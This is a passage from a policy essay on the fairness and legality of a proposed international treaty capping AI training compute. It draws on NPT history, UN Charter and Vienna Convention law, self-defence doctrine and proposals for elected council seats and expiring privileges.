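### Whether preventing a catastrophe justifies unequal means

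Defenders of an unequal treaty can reply that weak countries may gain the most from it. A deal between the great powers is the only protection a country such as Kenya has against an AI catastrophe, and the deal takes away the option of building superintelligence, which such a country never really had.

Most of the burden of a cap on training would also fall on the countries with the votes. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT), by contrast, let the great powers keep their weapons while other states went without.

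Buchanan and Keohane offer some support for this view, pointing out that powerful states usually threaten weak ones less inside an institution than outside it. Without a treaty, the United States could still cut off Kenya's supply of chips, and it would not have to explain itself to anyone.

This defence works only if the great powers actually stop. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, and each country contributes to it in proportion to its computing power. The United States and China would then account for about nine of the ten percentage points. Enforcing the limit perfectly against everyone else would reduce the risk only to about 9% while protecting the leaders' advantage, which would make the treaty a cartel justified on safety grounds.

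The danger of catastrophe also supports a limit, but it doesn't determine who should administer it. If a 10% risk of extinction is a good enough reason to search a data centre in Nairobi, it is at least as good a reason to let Kenyan inspectors into one in Nevada. And governments can exaggerate emergencies or be wrong about them, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

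People also disagree about how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. McBride and Thierer dismiss such scenarios as hypothetical and expect AI to bring large benefits to science and health. A poor country that agreed with them would think the treaty was delaying cures and economic growth because of other countries' fears. Its disagreement would not settle whether the treaty is legitimate, because everybody would suffer if it built superintelligence and turned out to be wrong. But it could fairly ask for a more neutral judge of the evidence than the world's two most powerful states. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to set limits, but its findings could make a limit easier for other states to accept.

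I think the defence justifies a good deal of inequality in enforcement, provided the great powers visibly keep to the same limit, but it does not justify letting them alone decide what the limit is.

### Consent and treaty law

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", but Article 27 gives five of them a veto. Lawyers reconcile the two by treating sovereign equality as equal legal status. Every state has the same right to its territory and independence, but states may agree to unequal votes, so equality mainly protects their right to refuse such terms. In the IMF, for example, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and major decisions need 85%, so it can block them on its own.

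Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. India never joined the NPT, so its nuclear tests did not violate that treaty. A country that stayed out of an AI treaty would likewise have no legal duty to keep to the limit, though the members could still refuse to sell it chips.

The Security Council can get around this because UN members have already agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. It could similarly impose an AI limit on all UN members. The five permanent members would be legally bound by the limit but could veto any penalty against themselves. Closing the legal gap this way would therefore bring back García Robles's complaint in full.

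Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state consented to it because of a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter. When governments negotiated the convention, 19 developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments objected, and the conference settled for a separate declaration that condemns such pressure but does not void treaties obtained through it.

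A coalition could use a chip embargo to get a reluctant state to sign a treaty, and the signature would be valid. If the coalition threatened to bomb the state's data centres, the signature might be void, but the state would need good evidence of the threat. Iceland argued that it had made a fisheries agreement with Britain in 1961 under pressure from the Royal Navy. In 1973 the International Court of Justice agreed that force makes a treaty void, but refused to consider Iceland's accusation because it was too vague.

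### Whether self-defence covers an attack on a data centre

MIRI's draft describes its Protective Actions as self-defence, but many governments read Article 51 of the UN Charter as allowing force only after an armed attack. Others accept force against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

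The closest precedent for an attack on a data centre is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel said it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Governments have since become less consistent. Hardly any protested when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States described its June 2025 strikes on Iran as collective self-defence. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted force against an imminent attack but concluded that a state facing a more distant danger should go to the Security Council.

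A training run is hard to fit into any of these readings. Its last few days might be the last chance to stop it, which resembles imminence. But MIRI worries most that the developers will lose control of the system, which would be an accident rather than an attack by the state. International law has a separate plea of necessity for acts that prevent a grave and imminent peril, but that plea cannot excuse aggression. The case would be stronger with evidence that a government meant to use its new system against its neighbours immediately.

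The attackers might instead argue that the target consented. A state that joined MIRI's treaty would have agreed beforehand to Protective Actions against itself. Members of the African Union have similarly accepted a founding treaty that allows the union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. It is disputed whether a state can irrevocably give such consent in advance. Doing so can be dangerous. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to preserve its constitution. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there.

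Consent cannot justify enforcing a treaty against a country that never signed it, and such a country may be the most likely target. Bombing its data centre without the Security Council's authorisation would almost certainly be illegal under current law. A government convinced that extinction was days away might attack anyway, but it should not expect other states to treat the attack as law enforcement.

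### The nuclear bargain

The NPT's unequal rules have strained the patience of non-nuclear states since 1970. In 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The nuclear powers made several promises to get one.

| Promise to the other members | What happened |
|---|---|
| Negotiations in good faith on disarmament (Article VI) | The world's stockpile fell from more than 60,000 warheads to about 12,000, but American and Russian limits lapsed in February 2026 |
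| Access to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) | About 30 countries have nuclear power, though suppliers restrict the most sensitive equipment |
| A decision after 25 years on whether to extend the treaty (Article X) | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
| A ban on nuclear tests, promised again in 1995 | Countries began signing one in 1996, but it has never come into force |

India considered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory from the start. After it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India also wanted the bomb because of China and for prestige, so its objection to the treaty served its interests. Ten years later, the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on trade with countries that lacked full inspections. Brazil and South Africa,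 which had given up their weapons programmes, saw India keep its own and get much the same access to nuclear trade.

Other critics wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons completely. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear bombs, voted against it, and no nuclear-armed state took part. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) reports that 101 states now back the ban, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

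The NPT's members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the immediate obstacle was a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes a deadlock over a single regional issue.

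The nuclear powers were also quarrelling with each other. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts the conference with the one in 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement. Yet Flatoff and Kimball found that all five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the deletions included support for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not entitle any state to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Great powers that agree on little else may still protect their shared privileges, and a US-Chinese council could do the same.

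### Whether resentment has reduced compliance

After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the nuclear powers that they could not neglect their own obligations and assume other states would keep theirs. Most other states have kept theirs so far. The treaty has 191 parties by the UN's count, and only North Korea has left it and built a bomb. The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Anger about Article VI does not seem to have been the main motive in any of these cases.

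Resentment is clearer when the nuclear powers ask for something new. After the discovery of how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA wrote an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access. More than 140 states have accepted it. Brazil has not, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also refused, mainly because Israel remains outside the NPT.

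Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviews the arguments on both sides and expects that signs of commitment to disarmament will increase support for non-proliferation, though many other things also influence governments. The record fits this fairly well. Unequal treatment has lost the treaty goodwill and stricter inspections, but it has not led many states to break the central rule.

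The same loss of goodwill would do more damage to an AI treaty. The definition of a nuclear weapon has hardly changed since 1970, whereas better algorithms make a fixed compute limit weaker every year. The Executive Council would have to keep tightening the limit, and would need help from other countries' customs officers, police and intelligence services. States that obeyed the original limit but delayed every revision could make it useless within a few years.

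Attacks may damage compliance more than broken promises do. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that one of them questioned the treaty's relevance after the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had its own reasons for wanting fewer inspections, but other governments will notice if accepting inspectors does not protect a country from attack. Pascolini (2026), in *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*, fears that some may begin to doubt whether giving up nuclear weapons is best for their security.

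### Identical limits and outside inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same ban on every member, and it led Russia and the United States to destroy their declared stockpiles under international inspection. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But identical rules did not make the great powers equally open to inspection. A law Congress passed in 1998 lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad.

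MIRI's limits are also the same for all countries, but they would not affect all countries equally. The agreement preserves access to existing AI, so American companies could keep selling models that nobody else would be allowed to build. To make the limits fairer, the treaty could require those companies to license the models to other members at cost.

Inspectors from third countries would help address the complaint that nobody watches the great powers. A Brazilian and a Swiss inspector at an American data centre could tell other states whether China's accusations were true. Washington and Beijing would worry about leaks, but they would already be admitting each other's inspectors, and a leak to Switzerland would be less dangerous than a leak to a rival's military.

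The nuclear powers have resisted much milder scrutiny. Early drafts at the 2026 conference would have required them to present reports on their own compliance for discussion in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the final draft limited this to the next cycle, dropped the requirement for interactive discussion and moved the session to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society.

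### Elected seats

Elected seats could give other countries a say without letting them outvote a great power on its own security. In 1965, the UN increased the number of elected members on the Security Council from six to ten. Because a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, any seven elected members can now block one by withholding theirs, even if all five permanent members support it.

An AI treaty could use this idea to stop the United States and China from loosening the limits together. Suppose seven elected members joined the Executive Council, and raising the compute threshold required the consent of both great powers and five of the seven. Each great power would keep its veto, but the two could no longer agree on larger training runs for themselves and present the deal to everyone else as an amendment. Of the remedies, this seems to offer the most protection for the smallest concession,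 though it would not help anyone punish a great power.

Deciding how to distribute the votes for those seats is harder. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people's say should match their stakes, and argues that on this view, equal votes produce illegitimate law when stakes are unequal. If the main stake is survival, votes should follow population, and India should have about four times as many as the United States. If the main stake is the computing power a country gives up, the United States should have most of the votes. One vote per state fits neither measure, but governments are used to it.

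### What middle powers and developing countries want

Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* supports a stronger claim, that global institutions that coerce people must ensure everyone has the means, such as food and health care, to secure basic capacities. By that reasoning, a treaty that forbids poor countries to develop advanced AI must give them some of the benefits of permitted AI, whether or not they need persuading to sign.

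The Montreal Protocol treated countries unequally, in favour of the weak. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and richer members have paid more than $4 billion towards those countries' costs. Every UN member has joined. Extra time would make no sense for limits on superintelligence, since one dangerous model is enough to do the harm, but a similar fund could pay for developing countries to use AI in hospitals and schools.

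Developing countries have mostly asked for access and a vote. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for poorer countries to have access to the technology. The group did not propose a limit on training.

Some in the middle powers want to catch up instead. Abecassis and colleagues, in a blueprint unrelated to MIRI's, warn that countries without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could restrict access, or fall behind. They propose that mid-sized economies pool their chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The European Union also plans five data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were as fast as H100s, the five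 centres together could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days.

Such a partnership would exceed MIRI's limit a hundredfold and add another power for the United States and China to satisfy. It would also give its members bargaining power, because Washington and Beijing would find it much harder to deny a seat to a group that could build frontier models than to one that could only object. If a treaty offered middle powers a vote early, they might not need to form such a partnership to get one.

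Shared computing leaves a country dependent on the United States and China if they can withdraw it over an unrelated dispute. Instead, the elected members could decide on withdrawals, and could approve one only after a finding that the country had broken the limit.

García Robles eventually took a different route and led the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco, in which Latin American states banned nuclear weapons from their own region in 1967. The treaty set the same limits for all its members, who then persuaded all five nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against them. Middle powers could agree on an AI limit among themselves and ask the great powers for commitments in return, though a region without superintelligence would still be exposed to one built elsewhere.

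### Expiry dates

The NPT originally gave its non-nuclear members some leverage, because it was due for renewal after 25 years. They gave up that leverage in 1995 in return for promises that the nuclear powers have largely not kept. An AI treaty that had to be renewed at regular intervals would let less powerful states demand better terms each time.

New START's limits on warheads lapsed when the treaty expired. If an AI limit lapsed during a quarrel over renewal, companies could start a dangerous training run within days. The great powers' privileges should therefore expire rather than the limit. The treaty could give the United States and China their special votes for ten years, after which renewing them would require the approval of a majority of the other members. If the members refused, the compute threshold and the inspections would stay in force while they negotiated a new council.

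The United States and China might leave rather than lose their votes. They would have to weigh leaving against ten years of other countries' cooperation. A council facing renewal would have some reason to treat those countries well.
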